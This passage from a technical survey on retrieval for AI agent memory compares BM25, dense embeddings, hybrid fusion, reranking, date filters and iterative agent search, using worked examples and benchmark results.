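
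The length correction can also lower the rank of the entry that contains the answer. In the earlier example, the forty bare reports of E-4471 would all outrank N2, which is longer because it gives the cause.

Finally, BM25 ignores word order, so "Priya manages Tomás" and "Tomás manages Priya" get the same score for any question. Robertson and Zaragoza report that methods which use word positions have brought only small gains in document search. They suspect that people can usually judge whether a document fits a query even with the words scrambled. Word order matters more for a memory that has to record who manages whom, though a reader who gets the full note can still see the order.

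### Splitting text into words

BM25 treats two strings as the same word only if the tokenizer, the program that splits text into units, produces the same unit for both. A tokenizer that splits at hyphens turns "E-4471" into "e" and "4471". The question "What was error 4471?" then finds N2, but so does a question about invoice 4471. If the tokenizer keeps the code whole, neither question finds N2. A builder can index both forms, and can do the same for file paths, which people sometimes quote in full and sometimes by the last part. The tokenizer also has to remove the ending from "Tomás's" to match it with "Tomás", and users who type "Tomas" will expect to find him too.

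Many tokenizers also apply stemming, which cuts words to a shared root, so that "manager" and "manages" both become "manag". *BM25S* (2024), a fast implementation of the formula, found that stemming raised the average score on a standard set of document collections. Removing function words made little difference overall, though it mattered more on a few collections. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) found that splitting words into the subword pieces that language models use caused small but consistent losses for BM25, because the pieces of a long word often have other meanings.

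An index can store a phrase such as "Satay House" as a single unit with its own rarity weight. Robertson and Zaragoza recommend this for names such as "White House", where matching only one of the words would be wrong. Someone has to choose the phrases, and a question that says only "the satay place" won't match "Satay House" unless the index also stores the separate words.

### Adding words to keys and questions

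BM25 matches only words that appear in the keys, so adding words to the keys can help. When Wu and colleagues added extracted facts to the keys of their conversation rounds, BM25's recall@5 rose from 47% to 55%. Neither of the two embedding models in the same test gained more than about two points. The extraction prompt told the model to replace pronouns with names, which probably helps keyword search most. Adding keyphrases instead lowered BM25's recall to 45%.

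If the assistant looks up who Priya is and adds "Tomás's manager" to N4's key on 18 May, N4 ties with N1 and N5 for Q3, and the reader gets Oslo. All three score 0.44 instead of 0.64 because "Tomás" and "manager" have become more common. Every keyword added to a key has this side effect. The added phrase will also mislead once Tomás has a different manager.

Added words can count differently from the original text. BM25F, an extension of BM25 that Robertson and Zaragoza describe, gives each field of a document its own weight. In its simplest form, a weight of five on a keyword field has the same effect as repeating those keywords five times in the entry.

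*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) describes Tenure, a system that stores each fact with a name and a list of aliases, so "k8s" finds the entry for Kubernetes. Tenure doesn't stem the aliases, and it indexes aliases of several words as phrases. Before ranking, it filters out entries from other projects and entries that newer ones have replaced. A search for an unfamiliar term fails the first time, and Tenure then records the term as an alias. Flynt prefers this initial failure to returning an entry that is merely similar.

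On Flynt's benchmark, Tenure passed all 77 single-question cases. A plain embedding search found every needed entry, but only 9% of what it returned belonged in the results. Flynt also designed Tenure, and the main store has only 35 entries. Much of the gap may come from Tenure's filters, which an embedding search could also use.

A model can add words to the question instead. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested searches over program code, where a request often describes a problem without naming the code involved. BM25 performed as well as an embedding index after one model call guessed the missing names. For Q2, a model could add "reverted", "release" and "rollback" to the search. N6 contains the first two, so its score would rise from zero to 1.15. The user has to wait for the model call before the search starts, and the call takes far longer than the search.

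Learned sparse models such as SPLADE build this expansion into the index. A neural network reads each entry and assigns weights to words in a fixed vocabulary, including related words that the entry doesn't contain, so N6 could get some weight for "rollback". The weights fit in an ordinary inverted index. On seven document collections, Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian found that SPLADE++, a later version, scored between 0.002 and 0.105 higher than their own engine on the 0-to-1 ranking measure. It also took about 160 milliseconds to process each document, which removes much of the advantage of fast indexing. SPLADE's vocabulary consists of subword pieces, so it breaks up a code like E-4471. A memory that relies on such codes should keep a plain keyword index too.

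### BM25 against embeddings on conversations

Several papers have compared the two kinds of search on the benchmarks described earlier. The table gives the percentage of needed evidence that each search found, except in the row for LoCoMo sessions, where it gives the percentage of questions for which a correct session ranked first. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | BM25 | Embedding search |
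|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, LongMemEval, whole sessions, top 5 | 63.4 | 72.0 and 72.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, LongMemEval, single rounds, top 5 | 47.2 | 58.9 and 66.0 |
| Lysenstøen, LoCoMo, whole sessions, top 1 | 64.0 | 51.9 to 66.4 |
| Lysenstøen, LongMemEval-S, 150 questions, top 5 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| *KITE*, LoCoMo, extracted entries | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| *KITE*, LongMemEval-S, extracted entries | 84.6 | 90.5 |

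Wu and colleagues reported an early result in 2024, using the long version of LongMemEval, which has about 500 sessions per question. BM25 trailed both embedding models they tested, Contriever and Stella. The 66.0 for Stella is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 58.2 for what looks like the same setting, but BM25 scored well below both figures.

Lysenstøen (2026), in *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*, found a much smaller gap between BM25 and embedding models. On LoCoMo, only the strongest of six embedding models beat BM25. On LongMemEval-S, BM25 nearly matched a very small embedding model, and both scored close to the maximum. LongMemEval-S has about 50 sessions per question, so five results cover about a tenth of the history, compared with a hundredth in Wu and colleagues' test. This difference in history length probably explains some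 of the disagreement between the two papers.

In *KITE*, keyword and embedding search ran over the same extracted entries, with the same reader and the same limit on retrieved text. Embedding search led by 5 to 6 points in recall and about 4 points in correct answers. Yuan, Su and Yao's LoCoMo scores in the previous section also favored embeddings, by 7 to 23 points. But Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian found BM25 the best single method on LoCoMo, though they used a small embedding model. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 ten results from either BM25 or Qwen3-Emb-4B, a much larger embedding model, and BM25 led on all six of their question sets. On the LongMemEval questions, BM25 scored 50.3% and the embedding model 21.3%. A gap that wide may be due more to how they split the text than to the ranking, but their test doesn't separate the two.

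All these benchmarks may overstate how well BM25 works, because their questions tend to reuse words from the evidence. Lysenstøen says this about LongMemEval-S. A user who asks about something from three months ago is less likely to remember the original wording. But the benchmarks consist of chat, so they may understate how well BM25 works on an agent's log, which has more codes and file paths.

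Lysenstøen's breakdown of the LoCoMo results by question type is more useful to someone building an agent than the averages. BM25 and the strongest embedding model both scored about 71% on single-hop questions. The embedding model led by about 12 points on multi-hop and temporal questions, and BM25 led by 8 points on adversarial ones.

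## Dense retrieval with embeddings

Dense retrieval uses a neural network called an encoder to turn each text into a vector, or embedding. The encoder is trained on many examples of which texts belong together, so it can place "undo the rollout" near "the release was reverted".

In the usual design, the bi-encoder, the system encodes each note when it arrives and stores the vector. When a question comes, it encodes only the question. Unlike a reranker, the encoder never processes the question and a note together, so each note's single vector has to serve for every later question. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so a builder who switches models has to encode the whole store again, which is another reason to keep the raw text.

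Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders of this kind in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. Both produce a vector for every token and then reduce these to a single vector. DistilBERT averages them into a vector of 768 numbers, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B keeps only the last token's vector, which has 2,560. Wikum and colleagues cut off texts at 350 tokens for DistilBERT and 512 for Qwen3, so anything later in a long chunk had no effect on its vector.

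### How an encoder learns

Training uses questions paired with passages that answer them, often from web search. In each step, the encoder processes a question, at least one right passage and some wrong ones, and the training program adjusts the encoder to raise the right passages' scores relative to the rest. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, used two right passages and thirty random wrong ones per question.

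A common measure of the error is the InfoNCE loss. For a question with one right passage, it is

loss = −ln( exp(s₁ / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all the passages )

where s is a passage's similarity to the question, s₁ is the similarity of the right passage, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. Wikum and colleagues set τ to 0.05. If the right passage scores 0.70 and a single wrong one scores 0.60, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the wrong passage also scores 0.70, the loss rises to 0.69. Wrong passages that score close to the right one therefore have the most effect on training. Random ones are usually about something else entirely, so many training programs look for "hard negatives", which resemble the right passage but don't answer the question.

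### Q2 with invented vectors

Suppose each vector had only three numbers, standing for software, reversing something, and people. Real embeddings are much longer, and their individual numbers have no such labels. In this invented example, Q2 ("Why did we undo the rollout?") is (0.60, 0.80, 0.00).

| Note | Invented vector | Cosine similarity to Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| N6 (release reverted) | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.96 |
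| N2 (E-4471, disk full) | (0.96, 0.00, 0.28) | 0.58 |
| N4 (Priya moved to Oslo) | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 |
| N3 (Tomás, peanuts) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.00 |

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point in the same direction. The program multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. All the vectors here have length 1, so N6 scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96, while BM25 gave it zero for the same question.

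### Finding the nearest vectors quickly

The simplest search compares the question's vector with every stored vector. For a million entries of 1,000 numbers each, that takes a billion multiplications per question. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of this work but occasionally misses a close match. One method sorts the vectors into groups in advance, perhaps 1,000 groups of 1,000, and searches only the ten groups whose centres are closest to the question's vector. That takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million, but it misses a good match that lies just inside a group it doesn't search. Another method links each vector to its near neighbours and follows the links toward the question's vector.

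A single agent rarely needs either method. If it saves 50 entries a day, it has about 18,000 after a year, and an ordinary processor can compare a question with all of them in milliseconds. Shorter vectors also reduce the work, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* describes a current model whose vectors a builder can shorten while keeping most of the accuracy.

### Why Q1 and Q3 can fail

For Q1 ("What caused E-4471?"), a dense search of the six notes should return N2, because no other note is about a failed build. Suppose the history also contains "The build failed with error E-4417 because a certificate had expired". The two notes differ by two swapped digits and a short clause, so their vectors will be nearly the same. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), compressing a text into one fixed-size vector preserves common concepts and filters out IDs and rare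 technical terms. If both notes reach the reader, it can check the code. But if the history has fifty build failures and the search returns ten notes, N2 may not be one of the ten.

Ordinary words can cause the same problem. S and colleagues measured angles between the embeddings of things people might like, using a small Qwen3 model. "Black tea" and "iced tea" were 33 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a search for one can easily return the other. Further training did not reliably fix this. On one training set, it widened the angle between the teas to 47 degrees but narrowed the angle between "feta cheese" and "wrestling" from 62 degrees to 45.

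For Q3 ("Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?"), dense retrieval has a better chance of finding N4 than BM25, which gave it a score of zero. N4 describes an office move, so its vector should be fairly close to that of a question about where someone works. Among six notes, that may be enough to retrieve it. But the system computed N4's vector from the words "Priya moved to the Oslo office", which don't connect Priya to Tomás. In a history with dozens of office moves, nothing in the question's vector favors Priya's move over the others, so N4 can easily drop out of the results.

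### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate notes have nearly the same vector, so they rank close together for any query. If one of the forty bare reports of E-4471 outranks N2, most of the others will too.

In *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, Hu and colleagues argue that summarizing the history doesn't solve this, because repeated summaries keep what the notes have in common and blur their small differences. Their system, xMemory, splits the history into episodes and extracts separate facts, constraints and updates from each. It then groups related items, and splits or merges the groups as new items arrive. It chooses which items to retrieve by how close they are to the question and how much they add to those already chosen. It includes original text only if that makes the language model less uncertain of its answer.

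The table compares xMemory on LoCoMo with a plain embedding search that returned 20 chunks, and with the same search followed by a program that prunes unimportant words. The reader was Qwen3-8B. The last two columns give the number of retrieved passages needed to cover all the content words of the correct answer, and the number of tokens in those passages.

| Method | F1 | Passages needed | Tokens in them |
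|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 36.5 | 10.8 | 1,979 |
| Plain search with pruning | 34.6 | 13.3 | 1,588 |
| xMemory | 44.0 | 5.7 | 975 |

More than half of xMemory's F1 gain came from searching the extracted items by ordinary similarity, which scored 40.8 without the selection steps. F1 fell to 38.6 when Hu and colleagues turned off the splitting and merging of groups. With GPT-5 nano as the reader, xMemory raised F1 from 38.9 to 50.0. These results support their argument about redundancy, but the plain search had no reranker, and they did not compare xMemory with a strong raw-text system such as RAW-RAG.

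A cheaper remedy is maximal marginal relevance, which lowers an entry's score if it resembles one already chosen. Suppose the search has picked one report of E-4471. The next report has a similarity of 0.89 to the question and 0.98 to the first report, so its adjusted score is 0.89 − 0.98 = −0.09. N2 is slightly further from the question, at 0.85, but its similarity to the first report is only 0.80. Its adjusted score is 0.05, and it goes in next. (These numbers are invented too.)

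Removing duplicates can discard information the agent needs. Answering "How often did E-4471 happen in May?" requires every report. An update can also look like a duplicate. "I've bought three tops from H&M" and "I've bought five tops from H&M" will have very similar vectors, so a rule that drops the second result as redundant may drop the current count.

### Dates and "now"

A note's vector stays the same as the note ages. "Priya joined the Lisbon office" was current in April and out of date in June, but its similarity to Q3 is the same in both months. The word "now" in the question doesn't help much, because the text of the notes doesn't mark them as current or old.

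Adding the date to the text before encoding makes it available to the encoder, but encoders handle dates poorly. *TEMPS* (2026) adds a separate embedding model that specializes in time expressions. It helped mostly in cases where a passage was on the right topic but from the wrong time. It added little on questions whose dates a simple date-recognition program could already resolve.

For most agents, it is simpler to store the date as a separate field and filter on it. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) describes a system that works out which period a question refers to, relative to when it was asked, and combines dense search with a filter on that period. It uses the date of the event instead of the date of the conversation, which matters for questions like the one about Caroline's support group in LoCoMo. *SwiftMem* (2026) keeps a time-sorted index for questions that name a period. A question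 such as "When did we book Satay House?" names no period, so it goes to the ordinary search.

Words like "last" and "most recent" don't specify a date range to filter on. In *EgoCITE* (2026), one agent gathers a broad set of candidates and a second favors those with the latest timestamps. For Q3, this would rank N4 above N1 if the first agent had found N4.

### The limit on what vectors can represent

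Some failures might come from the vectors having too few dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions limits which sets of results a search can return.

Take a store of n notes, each with a vector of length 1 in d dimensions (that is, made up of d numbers). Suppose that for every possible set of k notes, some question vector ranks those k above all the others, and that the lowest-scoring note in the set beats the best one outside it by at least 2γ. The quantity γ is called the margin. Weller and colleagues showed that

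d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k notes among n.

The proof compares two different sets of notes. The first contains a note A that the second lacks, and the second contains a note B that the first lacks. With the first set's question vector, A must score at least 2γ higher than B. With the second set's question vector, B must score at least 2γ higher than A. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at least 4γ from one question to the other. The vectors for A and B have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and moving the question vector changes the score difference by at most twice the distance moved. The two question vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

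Balls of radius γ around the question vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the smaller balls fit. There must be one for every set of k notes, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

A store of 10,000 notes has about 2.7 × 10³³ possible sets of k = 10 notes, so with γ = 0.1 the vectors need at least 33 dimensions. Current models use between several hundred and 4,096. The bound rises slowly with the size of the store, reaching 90 for ten billion notes, but quickly with k. For 10,000 notes and k = 100, it is 233.

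The formula gives only a minimum, so the number of dimensions actually needed could be higher. Weller and colleagues tested this by training the vectors directly on the correct answers, without text or an encoder. For k = 2, they found that 18 dimensions were enough for up to 99 documents, whereas the formula gives a minimum of 4 for 100 documents.

### The LIMIT test

To test whether real models have this problem, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 questions take the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

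The table compares ordinary embedding models, which keep a single vector per text, with BM25 and a multi-vector model. A multi-vector model keeps one vector per token, matches each token of the question to the most similar token in the entry, and adds up those similarities. The last two rows cover newer models and come from *Beyond the Limit*, the page on which the search company Mixedbread launched its own model. All figures are percentages.

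| Method | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever (single vector) | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embedding (single vector) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (single vector) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Voyage 4 Large | | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Newer models do no better on LIMIT, except for Wholembed v3, Mixedbread's multi-vector model. Gemini Embedding 2 scored below its predecessor, but Wholembed v3 is the first embedding model to beat BM25 on the test, according to Trilogy AI's *Late Interaction*.

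BM25 does well because each question repeats the exact name of an item in the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 key profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then ranked below most of the single-vector models.

### Is the number of dimensions to blame?

Weller and colleagues treated dimension as a fundamental limit, but noticed that it could not fully explain why models fail. Their directly trained vectors solved the 46-profile version of LIMIT in 12 dimensions, while real models with far more dimensions failed.

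S and colleagues pointed out that if each question has at most k correct documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to rank them first. LIMIT has two per question, so five dimensions would be enough. But for a store the size of LIMIT, the five-dimensional construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that when every set of k documents must be retrievable, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the vectors have. The minimum number of dimensions needed to come close to this margin is proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the store. For a fixed k, it therefore grows only with the logarithm of the store's size.

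This result also affects the earlier table of minimum dimensions. With k = 10, the best margin is about 0.16, so the margin of 0.1 that Weller and colleagues assumed is possible. With k = 100, the best margin is 0.05, so no number of dimensions is enough for a margin of 0.1, including the 233 listed as the minimum.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with directly trained vectors, replacing InfoNCE with the sigmoid loss. For k = 2, the vectors then needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Much of the difficulty in the original experiment therefore came from InfoNCE. Neither experiment used text, so it remains open whether the sigmoid loss would help an encoder that has to read real notes.

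Wikum and colleagues located the problem in real models more directly by keeping the stored document vectors fixed and using the answer key to calculate the best possible vector for each question. On LIMIT, these calculated vectors found every correct profile, even with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions. The Qwen3 encoder, after training on 700 of the 1,000 questions, answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for the other 300. The stored vectors were good enough, but the encoder had not learned to turn new questions into the right vectors. A multi-vector model with the same kind of training found 99.8%.

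Other training results are more encouraging for single vectors. S and colleagues raised a small Qwen3 model's recall@10 on held-out LIMIT questions from about 1% to 40%, but its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web-search questions, fell from 63% to 38%. Weller and colleagues trained a different model on questions about items that were not in the test, and it reached at most 2.8%.

### What this means for one agent's memory

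For an agent that retrieves ten notes at a time from 10,000, any current model has well over the minimum of 33 dimensions. The agent also needs to retrieve only the sets of ten notes that answer questions someone asks, not every possible set. The constant in Bangachev and colleagues' result is unknown in practice, but k log(n/k) is only about 70 here. So if the search misses N2 or N4, longer vectors are unlikely to help.

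Shorter entries may help more. A LIMIT profile packs almost 50 unrelated facts into one vector, much like a long summary of a user's preferences. In a simple mathematical model by S and colleagues, the chance that a wrong entry outscores the right one depends on the number of dimensions divided by the number of items in the entry, so halving the items helps as much as doubling the dimensions. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that single turns worked better than pairs with their stronger embedding model.

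Multi-vector search is another option, but it takes more storage because a 256-token chunk needs 256 vectors instead of one. With the 128-number vectors of GTE-ModernColBERT, that is about 33,000 numbers, 13 times as many as in a single Qwen3-Embedding-4B vector. One agent's history is small enough for this much storage to be manageable.

The strongest argument for multi-vector search comes from questions that combine several conditions, such as "Which lunches with Tomás or Priya were in Lisbon or Oslo?" *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some families of such questions, single vectors need exponentially many dimensions while multi-vector representations stay much smaller. The paper also introduces a shopping benchmark of 50,000 products with questions of this form, on which multi-vector models scored about twice as high as single-vector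 ones, even after both were trained on the task. An agent can often avoid the problem by storing people and places as separate fields and filtering on them.

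## Combining, reranking and repeating searches

BM25 found the note for Q1 but scored every note zero for Q2. Embeddings found the note for Q2 but can rank notes about similar build failures above the one for Q1. Hybrid search runs both methods on every question and merges the two ranked lists.

### Why the scores can't simply be added

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, while a BM25 score has no upper limit and grows with the number of matching question words and their rarity in the store. For Q1, N2 has a BM25 score of 0.57 in a store of six notes and would score about 2.4 in a store of 1,000, because "E-4471" would be a rarer word there. Its cosine similarity to the question would be the same in both stores. If a program added the two scores, the keyword search would gain influence only because the history grew.

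Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, added raw BM25 and cosine scores together on nine document collections. Rankings got much worse on the collections that the embedding model had trained on, where it was already strong. On the others, adding the scores often helped, because BM25 was the better search there and the cosine scores were too small to change its order much.

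For each question, they then divided every BM25 score by the highest one and rescaled the cosine similarities so that −1 became 0 and the highest became 1. The final score was 0.8 times the rescaled similarity plus 0.2 times the rescaled BM25 score.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion, or RRF, avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each entry's position in each list:

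score of an entry = sum over the lists of 1 / (c + the entry's rank in that list)

In reciprocal rank fusion, an entry missing from a list gets no score from that list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, set the constant c (usually written k), which is added to each rank, to 60. A large constant keeps a single list from dominating when it ranks an odd entry first. In their pilot test, which merged 30 rankings, the merged list had an average precision of 0.2145, compared with 0.2016 for the best single ranking. The merged list also beat the best single ranking with any constant from 0 to 500.

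The next table applies RRF to the three questions. For Q1, the store also contains the nearly identical note about error E-4417 from the previous section. The dense rankings are invented.

| Question | BM25 order | Dense order | Fused order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: What caused E-4471? | N2 | E-4417 note, N2 | N2, E-4417 note |
| Q2: Why did we undo the rollout? | none | N6, N2, N4, N3 | N6, N2, N4, N3 |
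| Q3: Which city does Tomás's manager work in now? | N1, N5, N3 | N1, N4, N5, N3 | N1, N5, N3, N4 |

For Q1, N2 scores 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 and the E-4417 note scores 1/61 = 0.0164, so the keyword search moves N2 above the note that the embeddings wrongly ranked first. For Q2, BM25 returns nothing, so the dense order doesn't change.

Fusion makes the results for Q3 worse. N4 was second in the dense list, but it scores only 1/62 = 0.0161 because BM25 didn't return it. N3, the peanut note, is near the bottom of both lists yet scores 0.0315. A system that keeps three results would find Oslo with embeddings alone but lose it after fusion. With c at 60, an entry ranked 61st in both lists outranks one that is first in one list and missing from the other. This hurts multi-hop questions in particular, because the second memory often shares no words with the question.

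RRF also discards the gaps between scores. If N2 has a BM25 score of 2.4 and the next note has 0.1, RRF treats them almost equally, as 1/61 and 1/62. Bruch and colleagues got better rankings from the weighted sum on all nine of their collections, by 0.015 to 0.032 on a 0-to-1 measure. Tuning the weight requires some questions with known answers, although they needed only a handful. RRF is a reasonable start for a builder who has no such questions.

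A compromise is to give each list its own weight within RRF, as in the formula in *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026). *EngramRAG* (Potineni, Giri and colleagues, 2026) fuses BM25, embedding and graph searches, choosing the weights separately for each question. On LoCoMo, the fused search had a recall@5 of 53.2%, against 48.7% for BM25 and 38.3% for a small embedding model. BM25 alone was slightly better at putting a needed memory first. The extra recall did not improve the answers of the 7-billion-parameter reader, whose F1 was 17.3 with the fused results and 18.3 with the embedding results.

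### Reranking with a cross-encoder

The usual reranker is a cross-encoder, which takes the question and one note together as a single input and outputs a relevance score. It can therefore compare "undo" in the question directly with "reverted" in the note. But the model must run once in full for every pair, and none of those runs can happen before the question arrives. This makes it too slow to use on a whole history, so it only reorders the candidates from a faster search.

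In LoCoMo tests for *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026), removing the reranker hurt performance more than removing any other retrieval step, including the hybrid search. But *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) scored 2.4 points higher on one LoCoMo conversation with its cross-encoder reranker off, a gain of about two answers out of 81, because the reranker had favored narrow matches over broadly relevant facts.

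Reranking helps little with Q3 because the cross-encoder scores "Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?" against "Priya moved to the Oslo office", and nothing in that pair connects Priya to Tomás. A reranker that reads all the candidates at once could make the connection if N1 and N4 were both among them.

### How many to fetch and how many to keep

In most tests, fetching about 50 candidates worked best. In *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a system that matches social media claims to scientific papers, varying the number from 20 to 100 made little difference, though 50 was best. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) also reports a peak at 50, and found that candidates 100 to 300 added more noise than relevance. For the reranker in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research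 Agent* (2026), gains leveled off or reversed after 30 to 40 documents, perhaps because the model reads many documents together and does worse on long inputs. RAW-RAG, in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, fetches more, starting with 128 windows and keeping 15.

Keeping about ten search results is sensible. On LoCoMo, *MemFit* (2026) lost 1.35 points of F1 when it kept five instead of ten. Keeping 20 or 30 brought no gain and made the prompt up to 2.65 times longer. Including the conversation turns around each result mattered more than any other component.

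The reranker also needs enough text from each candidate. In a test on long German documents in *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), BM25's order scored 0.564 on a 0-to-1 ranking measure. The commercial reranker Voyage Rerank 3 lowered the score to 0.430 when it was given only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, and raised it to 0.663 when it was given 8,192. A builder who stores whole sessions should therefore rerank chunks of them.

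A larger reranker isn't necessarily better. *MemReranker* (2026) reranked 50 candidates per question on LongMemEval, and general-purpose Qwen3 rerankers with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters scored within about 0.01 of each other. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained specifically on memory retrieval beat Gemini 3 Flash, with a mean average precision of 0.754 against 0.726. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) reduces computation in another way, by using relevance scores from earlier questions to estimate some of the new ones.

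### Filters

Filters remove entries by date, speaker or source. If someone asks "What did the assistant recommend for the Lisbon trip?", a speaker filter removes everything the user said about Lisbon. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system in which the searching model chooses filters on time, tag, source and speaker for each search and can open the original text behind a result.

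The program should filter before it ranks. If it takes the ten best matches from the whole history and then drops everything outside May, it may have nothing left, even if the store contains twenty relevant notes from May.

A filter can also remove evidence needed to answer the question. The word "now" in Q3 suggests searching recent notes, but a filter that starts on 1 May removes N1, the only note that names Tomás's manager. A less strict method is to rank entries with matching dates, people or places higher and keep the rest.

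### Searching again

Fusion, reranking and filters all work from the words of the original question. For Q3, the missing word is "Priya", which appears in the first note the search returns. An agent that reads the results can use that name in a second search. The example below uses BM25 alone.

| Search | Keywords and filter | Results | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tomás, manager, city | N1, N5, N3 | Priya became Tomás's manager in March, in Lisbon |
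| 2 | Priya, office | N4, N1 | Priya moved to Oslo on 18 May |
| 3 | Tomás, manager, from 18 May on | N5 | Tomás had a manager on 1 June, and no new name appears |

N4 scored zero in the first search but ranks first in the second, with 0.92 against 0.77 for N1. The third search checks whether someone replaced Priya. It can't prove that nobody did, but it finds no sign of a replacement, so the agent answers "Oslo". The store needs no graph for this because the agent links the notes when it reads them.

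### ReFind: an agent that searches raw chat logs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, built ReFind, a system modeled on research that found people look for old messages by combining keyword searches with scrolling and remembered dates. ReFind keeps the chat log as it is and builds a BM25 index over turns, each consisting of a user message and its reply. A language model can search, save results as notes, or finish. It gets at most four rounds, and each search returns five turns by default. A separate model call then answers from the saved notes, in date order.

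Four controls adapt the search to chat logs:

- Each result comes with the two turns before it and the two after it.
- RRF combines a turn's own rank with the rank of its session, so several weak matches in one conversation raise each other.
- The agent can set a date range.
- Sessions that an earlier search returned don't appear again.

One LongMemEval question, asked on 11 March 2023, is whether the user visited a museum with a friend two months ago. The first search found a visit with a friend in October, one with the user's father in February, and a museum lecture in January. The agent saved all of them and then searched only January. The correct answer was no, although the October visit matched the question's words best.

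On six question sets from MemoryAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini, ReFind averaged 58.2%, compared with 53.2% for the graph method HippoRAG 2 and 48.8% for a single BM25 search. Li and colleagues took the HippoRAG 2 and BM25 figures from the benchmark's paper. ReFind beat the single BM25 search by 17 points on single-hop questions and 13 on multi-hop ones. It scored only 8.8% on multi-hop questions about facts that later ones had replaced, the same kind of question as Q3, though no other method in the comparison did better.

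Li and colleagues also removed parts of ReFind one at a time, using GPT-5-mini on small samples of LongMemEval's S and M versions. The scores are percentages, averaged over three to five runs.

| Version | S (50 questions) | M (15 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReFind | 93.2 | 89.3 |
| One search only | 84.7 | 68.9 |
| Repeated BM25 without the four controls | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| No surrounding turns | 84.0 | 84.4 |
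| No session ranking | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| No date filter | 91.3 | 84.4 |
| Earlier sessions can reappear | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Embeddings instead of BM25 | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| BM25 and embeddings, fused | 91.3 | 86.7 |

One answer changes the score by 2 points on S and 6.7 on M, so the smaller differences mean little. The clearest result is that repeating the search and including the surrounding turns both help. Adding embeddings to BM25 did not improve the results, and Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that can rephrase its search already makes up for mismatched wording.

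### Training a model to look for missing evidence

ReFind uses a general-purpose model to choose the next search, whereas Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for that job in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*. Their system, MERA, extracts facts from each turn in advance and searches them with embeddings. In each round, a planner with 0.6 billion parameters writes new queries, and a verifier with 30 billion parameters selects the results that help answer the question. The selected facts go into a small graph that exists only for that question and guides the next queries, but every search still covers the whole store.

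During training, the planner received a reward for finding evidence that was still missing:

reward = x × (1 + p × (1 − x))

Here x is the share of the missing evidence that the new queries found, and p is the share of all the evidence that earlier rounds had found. If a question needs four turns and earlier rounds found two, new queries that find one of the other two earn 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625. Queries that find only the turns already found earn nothing.

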